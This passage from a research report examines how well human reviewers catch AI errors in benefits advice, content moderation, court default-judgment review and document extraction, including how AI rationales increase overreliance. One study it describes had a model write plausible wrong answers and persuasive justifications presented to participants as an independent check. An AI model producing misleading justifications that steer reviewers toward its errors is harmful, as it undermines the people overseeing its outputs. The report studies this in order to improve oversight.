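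An agency that audits its reviewers' written reasons could therefore miss the problem. The coders rated the reasons people wrote after a wrong suggestion about as highly as the reasons they wrote after a right one. The coders were rating the explanations, so they may not have heavily penalised a well-argued case for the wrong law.

Arguments on both sides did not make people more restrained either. When the AI suggested an overbroad provision, 91.7% of the arguments group and 81.5% of the single-suggestion group recommended a severe action such as removing the post or suspending the account. The difference was not statistically significant. The posts were illegal, so removing them would often have been reasonable, but Sekwenz and colleagues call these choices over-removal. To measure over-removal properly, they would have needed lawful posts that the AI wrongly called illegal. They also excluded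 participants who reported any of the harmless posts, so they could not test whether AI advice makes people report too much.

### Caseworkers and food-assistance rules

The German participants were ordinary users who might never file a second report. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers who deal with rules for a living. The caseworkers came from nonprofit organisations that help people in California apply for public benefits, and had about four years' experience on average. They do not decide claims, but their wrong answers could discourage an eligible person from applying or lead someone to leave income off a form.

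Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that official audits had found in real cases, and two audit experts confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only older or disabled clients could.

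A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without AI help, while the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside every question. The researchers generated the suggestions beforehand with language models. For each question, they chose the most helpful correct suggestion and, if they had one, the most plausible wrong one. They then varied how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, so the chatbot was right only 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others. They asked everyone not to use outside tools such as Google.

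Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the answers right. The questions were deliberately hard, and guessing would have scored 20 to 25%. Chatbots that were 96 to 100% accurate raised the average by 27 percentage points, to 76%. Chatbots that were 53 to 73% accurate still raised it by eight points.

Individual wrong suggestions did more harm than those averages show. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right. A right suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points, to about 20%. So a wrong suggestion led roughly half of the people who would have answered correctly alone to answer incorrectly.

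Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, defined as those that at least three-quarters of the control group got right. Accuracy on these fell by about two-thirds, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Many caseworkers therefore accepted an error they would probably have avoided without the AI, so knowing the rule was often not enough for reviewers to catch the error.

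Wrong suggestions also misled caseworkers on questions that required applying a rule to a client's circumstances, like the one about medical travel. The control group got about a third of these questions right, while caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got about 7% right. On other questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got about 20% right. Each test contained only four questions of this kind, but they resemble the housekeeper's case more closely than any others in either experiment. A suggestion about medical travel can accurately describe a real deduction and still be wrong for a healthy 40-year-old.

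Caseworkers could not look anything up, so the checking rate, c, was zero by design. The experiment therefore measures d0, the detection rate among outputs that people do not check, which was about 20% for plausible errors about benefit rules. A few more caseworkers may have rejected the suggestion but chosen another wrong answer. Adding citations to the suggestions might lower d0, since an official reference could make people less alert.

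The chatbot's net benefit depended on what caseworkers already knew. On the 35 questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 18, so the chatbot would have raised accuracy overall even if it had been wrong on three questions in five. On the easy questions, caseworkers' accuracy was already 75% or more without the chatbot, so a right suggestion could add at most 25 points, while a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 50. On those questions, the chatbot would do net harm if it was wrong more than about a third of the time, and possibly at a much lower error rate.

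### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers also made mistakes by not following correct advice. Those with the best chatbots would have scored about 98% if they had copied every answer, but they scored 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then fell behind. The gap was widest on hard questions. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of those questions right, though this was far better than the control group's 22%.

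The gap is well established, but its shape is less certain. Only 17 caseworkers had a chatbot in the middle range, between 80 and 93% accurate, and a straight line fits the results about as well as a curve that flattens out. Whether the gains stop or only slow down, an agency that pays for a more accurate chatbot will not get the full benefit.

Gosciak and colleagues think caseworkers rejected good advice because they did not trust the chatbot and could not judge its quality. There is strong evidence that they could not judge its quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). On average, they thought it was right about three-quarters of the time, and they reported using its suggestions about 70% of the time. How often they agreed with it did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, or between the beginning and end of the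 test.

A steady rate of agreement is enough to explain both kinds of error. Suppose a caseworker accepts three out of four suggestions, whatever their quality. The caseworker would score 75% with a perfect chatbot and look too sceptical, but would accept three-quarters of a poor chatbot's mistakes and look too trusting. Telling caseworkers to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so reducing both requires caseworkers who can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

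Caseworkers took about as long with suggestions as without them, typically 37 seconds per question compared with 38. Since those with a chatbot also had a paragraph to read, they presumably spent less of that time working out the answer themselves. Tiredness or boredom may also have contributed, as 37% of participants failed a mid-test check of whether they were reading carefully. Their results were broadly similar to everyone else's, and Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

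### A chatbot that does cite the rules

The suggestions in the experiment gave an answer and a rationale but did not quote or cite policy documents. The chatbot that inspired the study does show the passages it draws on. Nava, a company that builds technology for public services, designed it to answer caseworkers' questions from a fixed set of approved sources, and says the citations are meant to let caseworkers "confirm before they act". According to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025), the language model writes the summary but does not handle the citations. This should prevent fabricated citations and altered quotations, but the model can still summarise a passage wrongly or choose one that does not apply to the client.

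Nava tested the chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of them used it, entering 14 prompts each on average, or about one a week, and that use declined over time. Their summary of the results covers uptake, satisfaction and reading level, but does not report how often caseworkers opened the sources or whether doing so helped them catch errors.

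Interviews and usage data from the pilot suggest that the citations affected trust. In Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), the designer Ryan Hansz writes that caseworkers trusted the chatbot more than a broad Google search because every answer showed its sources. They also used it to double-check steps and required documents before advising clients, so they were checking their own work against the chatbot's answers. A caseworker quoted in Nava's *Assistive Chatbot* was pleased not to have to leave the chatbot to search for answers.

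None of this is evidence of overreliance, since Nava chose the sources carefully and it is sensible to trust them more than a random web page. But in their comments, caseworkers valued citations as a mark of quality and a way to save time, which doesn't tell us whether they also used the citations to verify answers.

Some more cautious caseworkers preferred to check each programme's official website, or wanted to see when Nava had last updated an answer, because they feared passing on an old rule. That fear is reasonable. Gosciak and colleagues note that a recent federal law removed many immigrants, including refugees and people granted asylum, from eligibility for SNAP. A chatbot could quote last year's manual word for word and give a refugee the wrong answer. A caseworker who followed the link would catch the mistake only if the linked page was up to date, so a date on each answer might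 help more than a longer quotation.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This estimate comes from the experiment with 125 caseworkers, in which the suggestions had no citations, so it doesn't show how much a tool with citations would help. The 40% is a relative increase. In the experiment, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%.

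The experiment also did not use Nava's chatbot as it stood. When the researchers tested the real chatbot, it answered 85% of their multiple-choice questions correctly and 76% of the open-ended versions. Caseworkers ask open-ended questions, so about one answer in four might be wrong on problems as hard as these. Based on the German figures, arguments would beat a single suggestion from an AI that errs this often, by about 80% to 77%, but the two tasks are too different for that to be more than a guess.

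### The same advice with and without its citation

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a rule citation. In the German study, Sekwenz and colleagues varied the number of provisions the AI discussed and the arguments it gave for them. The AI's answer was itself the name of a provision, so removing the citation would have removed the advice. In the California study, Gosciak and colleagues compared correct, incorrect and missing advice. Whenever the AI gave advice, it included a rationale but no citation.

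Researchers have made the missing comparison in other settings. Kim and colleagues made it for web sources, and *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that people rated a chatbot's wrong statements about data as less accurate when citations linked the statements to the steps of the analysis. Those are record citations, though, and a wrong step in an analysis may be much easier to spot than a genuine rule that does not apply.

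Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding verbatim policy citations, mainly in the hope that caseworkers will accept more good advice. They add that this would work only if caseworkers had the time and motivation to verify the advice, and they are now studying whether citations improve accuracy. Accuracy alone could be misleading, because it can rise even when citations deepen overreliance. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot is right 85% of the time, and caseworkers answer correctly after 73% of its right suggestions and 20% of its wrong ones, so they get about 65% of all answers right. If citations made them trust all its suggestions more, those rates might change to 83% and 12%. Overall accuracy would then rise to about 72%, while the share of the chatbot's errors that caseworkers correct would fall by two-fifths.

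A better test would show caseworkers the same right and wrong suggestions with and without the quoted rule, let them open the full policy, and report results for right and wrong suggestions separately. Its designers would also have to decide how much of the rule the wrong suggestions quote. In the question about medical travel, a wrong answer for the healthy 40-year-old could quote the whole rule, including the condition that the client must be older or disabled, and a caseworker who read it would have a good chance of catching the mistake. If the answer quoted only the sentence that allows the deduction, the quotation would be accurate but would make the wrong answer more convincing. An experiment that used only one version could find that citations help or that they harm, depending on which version it used.

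## Checking debt cases against a statute in Los Angeles

In Nevada's appeals, the AI supplies the law to a referee who has already heard the facts. In Los Angeles debt cases, reviewers apply the same few rules every time, but the facts are scattered across an average of 55 pages of filings per case. Researchers at Stanford University have built an AI assistant that finds and quotes those facts, and have tested it with law students.

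The cases end in default judgments, which Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice* describes as "an automatic loss when a party fails to take any action". The plaintiffs are debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid consumer debts from the original lenders and try to collect them. People may not recognise the company that is suing them, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. When nobody disputes a claim, court staff may be the only people who could notice that it is too old or too large.

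Under California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, in force since 2014, a debt buyer cannot get a default judgment without submitting certain documents and a sworn declaration that they are authentic (Judicial Council of California, 2017). If the debt buyer has not complied, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" under section 1788.60 (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the court's judges and attorneys to identify seven requirements that staff check (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Several concern the charge-off, which is when the original lender writes the debt off as a loss.

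| Requirement | What the filings must show | Civil Code sections |
|---|---|---|
| Request matches complaint | The debt buyer requests no more than it asked for in the complaint | None listed |
| Agreement to debt | A contract, or a monthly statement recording a purchase, last payment or balance transfer | 1788.60(b) |
| Sworn declaration | A declaration under penalty of perjury by someone with personal knowledge of the business records | 1788.60(a) |
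| Charge-off balance | The amount owed at charge-off, with sworn evidence | 1788.58(a)(4), 1788.60(a) |
| Last payment date | The date of the last payment, with sworn evidence, no more than four years before the lawsuit | 1788.58(a)(5), 1788.60(a) |
| Debtor address | The debtor's name and last known address from the charge-off creditor, with sworn evidence | 1788.58(a)(7), 1788.60(a) |
| Chain of title | Everyone who bought the debt after charge-off, with sworn evidence | 1788.58(a)(8), 1788.60(a) |

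The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff for review. Worledge and colleagues used the weekly caseload and available attorney hours to estimate that staff spend an average of four minutes on each case.

To see which defects get past the court, the researchers audited 188 cases in which it had granted a debt buyer default judgment. Three law students checked each case independently, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority view settled each point. In 4% of cases, they found a defect that should have barred judgment altogether, such as a debt past the four-year limit. They found inconsistencies that should have reduced the award in 10% of cases, and errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment in 32%.

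Worledge and colleagues say there may be more than a thousand erroneous judgments a year in Los Angeles. Four per cent of 30,000 requests is 1,200, but 4% of the 188 audited cases is only seven or eight, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. The audit also covered only debt buyers, while the 30,000 requests may include other creditors.

### Finding the quotation before writing the answer

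Most chatbots write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer and look for sources afterwards. The Stanford system, called the Default Assistant, reverses the order. It breaks each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives a date of last payment, and handles most of them in the same way:

1. Software converts the filings, some of which are scanned images, into text and stores them page by page.
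2. A search retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to the question.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables needed to answer it.
4. Ordinary software looks for each quotation in the filings, ignoring differences in spacing and tolerating small mismatches. It finds tables by their values.
5. The software replaces the model's version of each passage with text copied from the filing and discards any passage it cannot find.
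6. The model receives the surviving passages and only then writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

In one example, the assistant reports that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022 and quotes the relevant sentence from page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer can click through to that page, where the sentence is usually highlighted, before deciding whether the case meets the requirement.

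This procedure should stop the assistant from presenting invented quotations as evidence, the kind of failure that has put non-existent precedents into court filings. It should also prevent altered quotations, because the reviewer sees copied text. The model cannot fabricate the rule either, because people wrote the requirements and their section numbers into the tool, and the model chooses only the evidence.

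But a genuine quotation can still be poor evidence. Suppose a complaint gives December 2022 as the date of the last payment, but the account statement shows that the December entry was a late fee and the debtor last paid in 2018. The assistant could quote the December entry accurately and wrongly conclude that the lawsuit was filed on time. That would be a misgrounded record citation, and a reviewer who only checked that the quotation was in the file would miss the error.

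A finding that evidence is missing is harder to check. The assistant has no passage to quote, so a reviewer has to search the filings to verify that a case lacks proof of ownership. The proof might be on a page that the assistant did not retrieve, although Worledge and colleagues report that such failures were rare in the 20 cases they used for development. The matching step could also make proof appear to be missing by discarding a real quotation that it failed to locate.

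The software could also misread a digit in a balance when it converts a scanned document. The wrong figure could then match the converted text, and the reviewer would have to look at the original page to notice the error.

The procedure also does not protect against mistakes in the list of requirements. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, warns in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026) that a mistake in a court-wide tool can recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. If the list misstated a time limit, the error would affect every case, and accurate quotations would not reveal it. Schwartz wants courts to be able to see both which rule a tool applied and what it reviewed.

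### The trial

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The students then worked on 12 cases each, in separate rooms with or without the assistant, and could consult printed reference materials. They had up to ten minutes per case to mark every requirement as satisfied or not.

The analysis covers 204 case reviews from each group, 408 in total. At 12 cases each, the 66 students would have produced 792, and the paper does not explain the difference.

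Students with the assistant were correct about 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for those without it. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, or about 4.3 minutes per case instead of 5.8. Even the faster group took slightly longer than court staff do. Their confidence did not rise significantly with the assistant.

The clearest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Errors fell by 62% on the charge-off balance, 48% on the debtor's address and 47% on the last payment date. Errors also fell by 44% on chain of title, which takes more reasoning, but that drop was not statistically significant. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that AI help improves decisions when an answer is easier to verify than to find.

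However, the law students who labelled the cases agreed least about the charge-off balance, where the biggest gain appeared. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement. Using the majority of three opinions as the answer key helps, but some of the participants' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements.

### Defects caught and valid claims rejected

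The trial's main accuracy figure gives equal weight to missed defects and to rejections of requirements that the debt buyer had met. The table separates these two kinds of mistake, using counts calculated from the rates that Worledge and colleagues report.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Wrongly rejected without AI | Wrongly rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
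| Last payment date | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| All | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

The assistant's users made 76 fewer errors, and 68 of the errors avoided were wrongful rejections. On the charge-off balance, the 62% reduction in errors came from 17 fewer wrongful rejections and one more defect caught. So the assistant mostly stopped students from rejecting valid paperwork. That helps debt buyers and saves the court some delay, but it does not protect defendants.

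The court seems rarely to make this mistake. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, it rejected none on these grounds, although the audit found six with defects that should have barred judgment. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students' readiness to reject cases left less room for the assistant to improve detection, and that it could help court staff catch more defects. This is plausible because staff who miss nearly all defects have more room to improve. But they would have to act on the assistant's warnings, and the trial cannot show whether they would.

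The detection results are fragile because there were few defects. For the debtor's address, the share caught fell from 0.68 to 0.63 with the assistant, a difference of one defect out of 19. For the charge-off balance, the share rose from 0.79 to 0.86, again a difference of one defect. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, analysed 217 reviews per group and reported that the charge-off share fell from 0.82 to 0.76 with the assistant. Removing 13 reviews from each group reversed the direction of that result.

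The one large improvement was in spotting requests that exceeded the complaint, where detection rose from 11 to 17 out of 18. Worledge and colleagues write that this change reflects a difference over only one or two cases, which can account for the six extra detections only if several students reviewed the same defective case. Wrongful rejections on this requirement also rose, from 13 to 18, so overall accuracy barely changed.

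For the most serious defects, which should have barred judgment altogether, unaided students caught eight of 11 and assisted students nine.

Published summaries can make the results seem stronger than they are. Pew reports that AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those figures match the largest statistically significant gains on single requirements in the earlier version. In the newer version, errors fell by about 46% and time by 26% across all seven requirements. Most of the errors avoided were wrongful rejections, though a reader might take "errors" to mean unjust judgments against debtors.

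### When the assistant was wrong

A reviewer can catch a debt buyer's mistakes without catching any of the AI's. The error detection rate, D, covers only the AI's wrong recommendations. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, the assistant was wrong on about 106 of the 1,428 requirements the students reviewed, or roughly 7%. It could err by missing a real defect or by flagging a requirement the debt buyer had met.

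Worledge and colleagues report that the law students corrected most of these mistakes, which puts D above 0.50. This is far better than the California caseworkers' rate of about 20%. But the caseworkers could not look anything up and had several answers to choose from, while the law students had the whole case file and only two options, so the quotations may account for only part of the difference.

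Students still sometimes relied too much on the assistant, even with the quotations in front of them. When it was wrong, they gave somewhat fewer right answers than students who reviewed the same cases without it. The differences were small, a few cases per requirement, but they appeared across requirements.

Users also rejected some correct recommendations. They made 91 errors in all. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's 106 mistakes, they accepted at most 52, so at least 39 of their errors came from overriding the assistant when it was right. They did slightly better than the assistant alone, which would have scored about 92.6%.

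The researchers recorded the students' decisions, time and confidence, but don't report how often students opened a cited page, so the checking rate, c, is unknown. Students could read the quotation without clicking. That was often enough to answer a question such as whether the complaint gives a date, but not the harder question of whether other evidence contradicts that date.

### The rule both groups could see

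The trial does not test whether citing a rule helps or harms reviewers, because students with and without the AI assistant worked from the same list of requirements. Where a requirement came from the Civil Code, the screen could show its section number beside the question for both groups. Only students with the assistant saw the AI's recommendation, its explanation and the supporting quotations.

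The 5.3-point gain is therefore the effect of an AI recommendation with a rationale and record citations, compared with no AI. It does not show how much the quotations contributed. A bare "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" from an AI that is right 93% of the time might have raised accuracy as much, and overreliance could have been higher or lower. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group who saw the recommendations without the quotations. The quotations may well have helped, as clickable sources did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

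Removing the section numbers from one group's screens would have been a weak test of rule citations, because the sections were the same in all 12 cases and the students had just spent 80 minutes learning what those sections required. After the first case or two, they would have learned almost nothing new from a section number. Rule citations matter more when the AI chooses among many rules, as it does in Nevada, and the reviewer cannot tell from memory whether it has chosen well.

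Court staff can also see the rule without an AI, because the form that debt buyers must file, the Judicial Council of California's *Request for Entry of Default* (2020), cites Civil Code sections and notes that business records must support the facts. Yet the audit found defects in many cases the court had granted, so having the rule in front of them was evidently not enough for staff who had four minutes to search dozens of pages.

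A detailed checklist, which a court could adopt without buying any software, may help reviewers more than AI assistance does. Students using a checklist but no AI caught eight of the 11 most serious defects, while the court, which has no standard checklist of this kind, caught none of the six in its random sample. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist may have improved the students' accuracy. The students also had fresh training and more than twice as long per case, so the comparison cannot isolate the checklist's effect. Still, the gap between the court and the students without AI is much wider than the gap between students with and without AI.

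### Highlighting and summaries

The Default Assistant both points to passages and states a conclusion. An earlier experiment tested these two kinds of help separately and together. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 students from nine US law schools to read three legal complaints and answer detailed questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw the complaint with words highlighted, some saw both, and the rest had no AI help. The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the AI's summary.

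Students without AI took about 22 minutes, while those with highlighting alone took about 16, or 29.7% less. The summary alone did not significantly reduce the time, and students who had both took longer than those with highlighting alone. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

These results are limited evidence that directing people to the record helps and giving them a conclusion does not, because no single sentence could answer questions as detailed as where a company had its address for service. The highlighting also did not simply direct students to the answers. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers it covered, and a companion study found that it did not change how readers divided their time between sections. It is unclear why highlighting made students faster.

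The experiment also didn't test whether the students could catch AI errors, because Nielsen and colleagues wanted to study good assistance. They used only complaints for which two attorneys had both judged the AI's output ready to publish, which excluded 42 of the 100 they started with.

A smaller study they describe, by Milda Norkute and colleagues, is closer to a reviewer's work. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints for accuracy and writing quality. The same kind of highlighting cut their average time from 148 seconds to 83, and they said it made them trust the summaries more. With only two participants and no numerical measure of quality, the study cannot show whether the faster checking was as thorough.

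### Testing the assistant in court

The Los Angeles trial lasted one four-hour session, too short to show whether overreliance grows or shrinks over months of use. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court to find out. In August 2026, Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab Win Grant* announced up to three years of funding to test the assistant and several other tools in real court settings. The announcement describes the team as already "piloting and evaluating" them but gives no results. The same court is also piloting other AI tools from the company Learned Hand, according to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026).

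When court staff use the assistant, they will have more experience with debt cases than the students did and less time for each one. In the trial, the assistant made about one mistake for every two cases, which gave students frequent reminders to check it. GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. That would be good for defendants overall, but staff might then check less often and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

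Measuring that share in a working court will take a lot of work. The right answers must be established separately from staff decisions, because the aim is to find out whether staff miss the assistant's mistakes. In the audit, this took three people a combined 42 minutes per case, more than ten times as long as the court's staff spend reviewing one.

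## Source passages compared with AI explanations

The students in Los Angeles saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and quotations together, so the trial could not show which of them helped. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who work mostly for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, came closer to separating the effects. They had people check an AI's answers using either source passages or an AI's explanation, but never both.

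### Three ways to check the same answers

Researchers and lawyers increasingly use language models to extract facts from documents into a table, which someone then has to check. Irons and colleagues created a small version of this task from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, an AI filled in five fields: where the study took place, which digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The team then recruited 162 Americans online to mark each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

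The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers prompted the same model to write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer moved a Scottish study to Alberta, Canada, and another replaced motion-activated cameras with drones.

A third of the participants could open and search the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked closest to the answer's wording. The rest saw an explanation written by a language model.

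| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per right judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People with explanations reached almost the same score in little more than half the time. Worryingly, though, they accepted 86.5% of the answers, while someone who judged every answer perfectly would have accepted about 70%.

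### From accuracy to error detection

Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to estimate the error detection rate, D. Let A be accuracy, P the share of answers people accepted, and R the share of right answers they accepted. With 70% of the answers right and 30% wrong,

A = 0.7R + 0.3D

P = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves A − P = 0.3(2D − 1), so

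D = 0.5 + (A − P)/0.6

- Full article: 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6 ≈ 0.74
- Three passages: 0.5 + (0.831 − 0.647)/0.6 ≈ 0.81
- AI explanation: 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6 ≈ 0.40

People with passages caught about four in five of the AI's errors, compared with about two in five for people with explanations. Putting D back into the first equation implies that people wrongly rejected about 9% of right answers with the full article, 16% with passages and 2% with explanations.

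These detection rates are approximate because the 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the true share of wrong answers were 27% or 33%, though, each rate would move by less than four percentage points. The estimates also agree with the researchers' analysis of the wrong answers, in which people with explanations did significantly worse than people with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) and people with passages (by 1.78). The seven-point gap between passages and the full article is small enough to be due to chance.

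Overall accuracy fell much less than error detection because most answers were right. Compared with the full article, explanations lowered detection of wrong answers by 33 percentage points, but only 30% of the answers were wrong, so this reduced accuracy by ten points. Explanations also kept people from rejecting some right answers, which offset five of those points.

If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would make fewer total mistakes with explanations than with the full article if the AI were wrong less than about 18% of the time. Suppose it is wrong on 100 of 1,000 answers, the rate in Nevada's contract. With explanations, people would accept 60 wrong answers and reject 17 right ones, for 77 mistakes. With the full article, they would accept 26 wrong answers and reject 82 right ones, for 108 mistakes. An agency that chose explanations because they led to fewer total mistakes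 would accept more than twice as many of the AI's wrong answers.

### Automating the search or the decision

Irons and colleagues explain the gap by drawing on older automation research, which distinguishes tools that only automate the search for information from tools that also automate the decision. Automating the search usually helps, but automating the decision tends to make people disengage, so they know less about the case and are worse at noticing mistakes. The passages only gave readers relevant text, while the explanation also gave them a conclusion.

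That account fits the results, but the two kinds of support also differed in other ways. People given explanations could not open the article, so they had nothing to compare the AI's argument with. A referee who doubted a draft could at least look up the statute.

The instructions may also have made the explanations too persuasive. They told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted that model to justify the answer it was given. Participants thought they were getting a second opinion and often got a defense of the answer instead, so accepting the explanation's conclusion was more reasonable than the 40% detection rate suggests. A tool that described its explanations honestly might do less damage.

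Despite the prompt, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The researchers kept these explanations, which revealed the error. When the explanation defended the wrong answer, people probably detected fewer than 40% of the errors.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reviewers who don't open the support. The researchers excluded a participant's responses to an article if the participant hadn't opened its support, and for passages and explanations they required at least four openings for five answers. Their figures are therefore close to d1, the detection rate among outputs that people check. If reviewers open one source in ten, passages behind a button would help them catch few errors, whereas they could read a rationale printed in the draft without clicking.

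Participants rated all three kinds of support about equally trustworthy, between 5.5 and 5.7 out of 7, and were equally confident in their judgements, so their opinions would not have revealed the problem. Only their trust in the AI that had written the answers was higher when they saw explanations.

### Answers that no single passage can settle

The passages did less well when an answer drew on several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues compared the two simple fields, location and technology, with the three that needed a list or a summary. On the simple fields, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. On the other three, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

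The two groups without the article also erred in opposite directions on these fields. Explanations made people accept more answers, while people with passages accepted fewer than those with the full article. Irons and colleagues speculate that readers rejected an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it. They call this part of the analysis exploratory, but there is reason to expect such a pattern, because readers can confirm from one paragraph that a study took place in Scotland but can't tell from three whether a list of threats is complete.

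In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos discusses an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as much work as reading the passage, and people simply accepted the AI's answer.

### Highlights and reasons beside a verdict

Many real tools show a passage together with a verdict, but Irons and colleagues did not test that combination. *AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to it. In that study, 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They first studied guidelines that defined good praise as specific and recognising effort, instead of just saying "good job".

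Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In one they had no AI help, and in another they saw only GPT-4's verdict. In the other three, the verdict came with written reasons, with highlights on the words GPT-4 classified as meeting the guidelines, or with both. The verdict was wrong on four of every 20 responses. The percentages below combine the researchers' results for tutors and for other participants.

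| What people saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% | 15% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 77% | 14% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 78% | 12% |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, whether or not people also saw highlights. Highlights had no significant effect on either. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a rationale made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

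Seeing the verdict raised the error rate on those responses by 18 points, and seeing the reasons as well added only about six more. This supports the idea that automating the decision is the main danger. It also suggests that citations to the record have limited benefit, because pointing people to the relevant words did not undo the effect of telling them the answer first.

However, the highlights were a weaker aid than Irons's passages. Participants could already see the whole response, which was short, so highlighting saved them almost no searching. They took 11 seconds or more per response with highlights, compared with six or seven with the verdict alone. The errors were also hard to spot, since people without AI misjudged about half of these responses.

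Experience gave some protection against the AI's errors. Without an explanation, tutors followed 66% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 76% for the other participants. With written reasons, those figures rose to 75% and 80%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The researchers did not report a test of whether written reasons affected tutors more, so the narrower gap may be due to chance. If the effect is real, written reasons would weaken the expertise that agencies count on when they put a professional at the end of the process. Tutors also rejected more of the AI's right verdicts, so their overall accuracy was lower than that of the other participants.

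### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

Those two experiments used questions with fairly clear answers. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examines a decision that depends more on judgement. Researchers from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, had 228 people screen 48 real proposals submitted to a challenge on global health equity. Of the 228, 72 were experts connected with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and the other 156 were community volunteers.

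The screeners used fixed criteria to decide whether each proposal should go on to the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning a screener could check them against facts in the application, while others called for an opinion. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and a GPT-4 recommendation with a written rationale.

Screeners who had AI assistance were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who didn't. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, including a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. When the criteria were subjective, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

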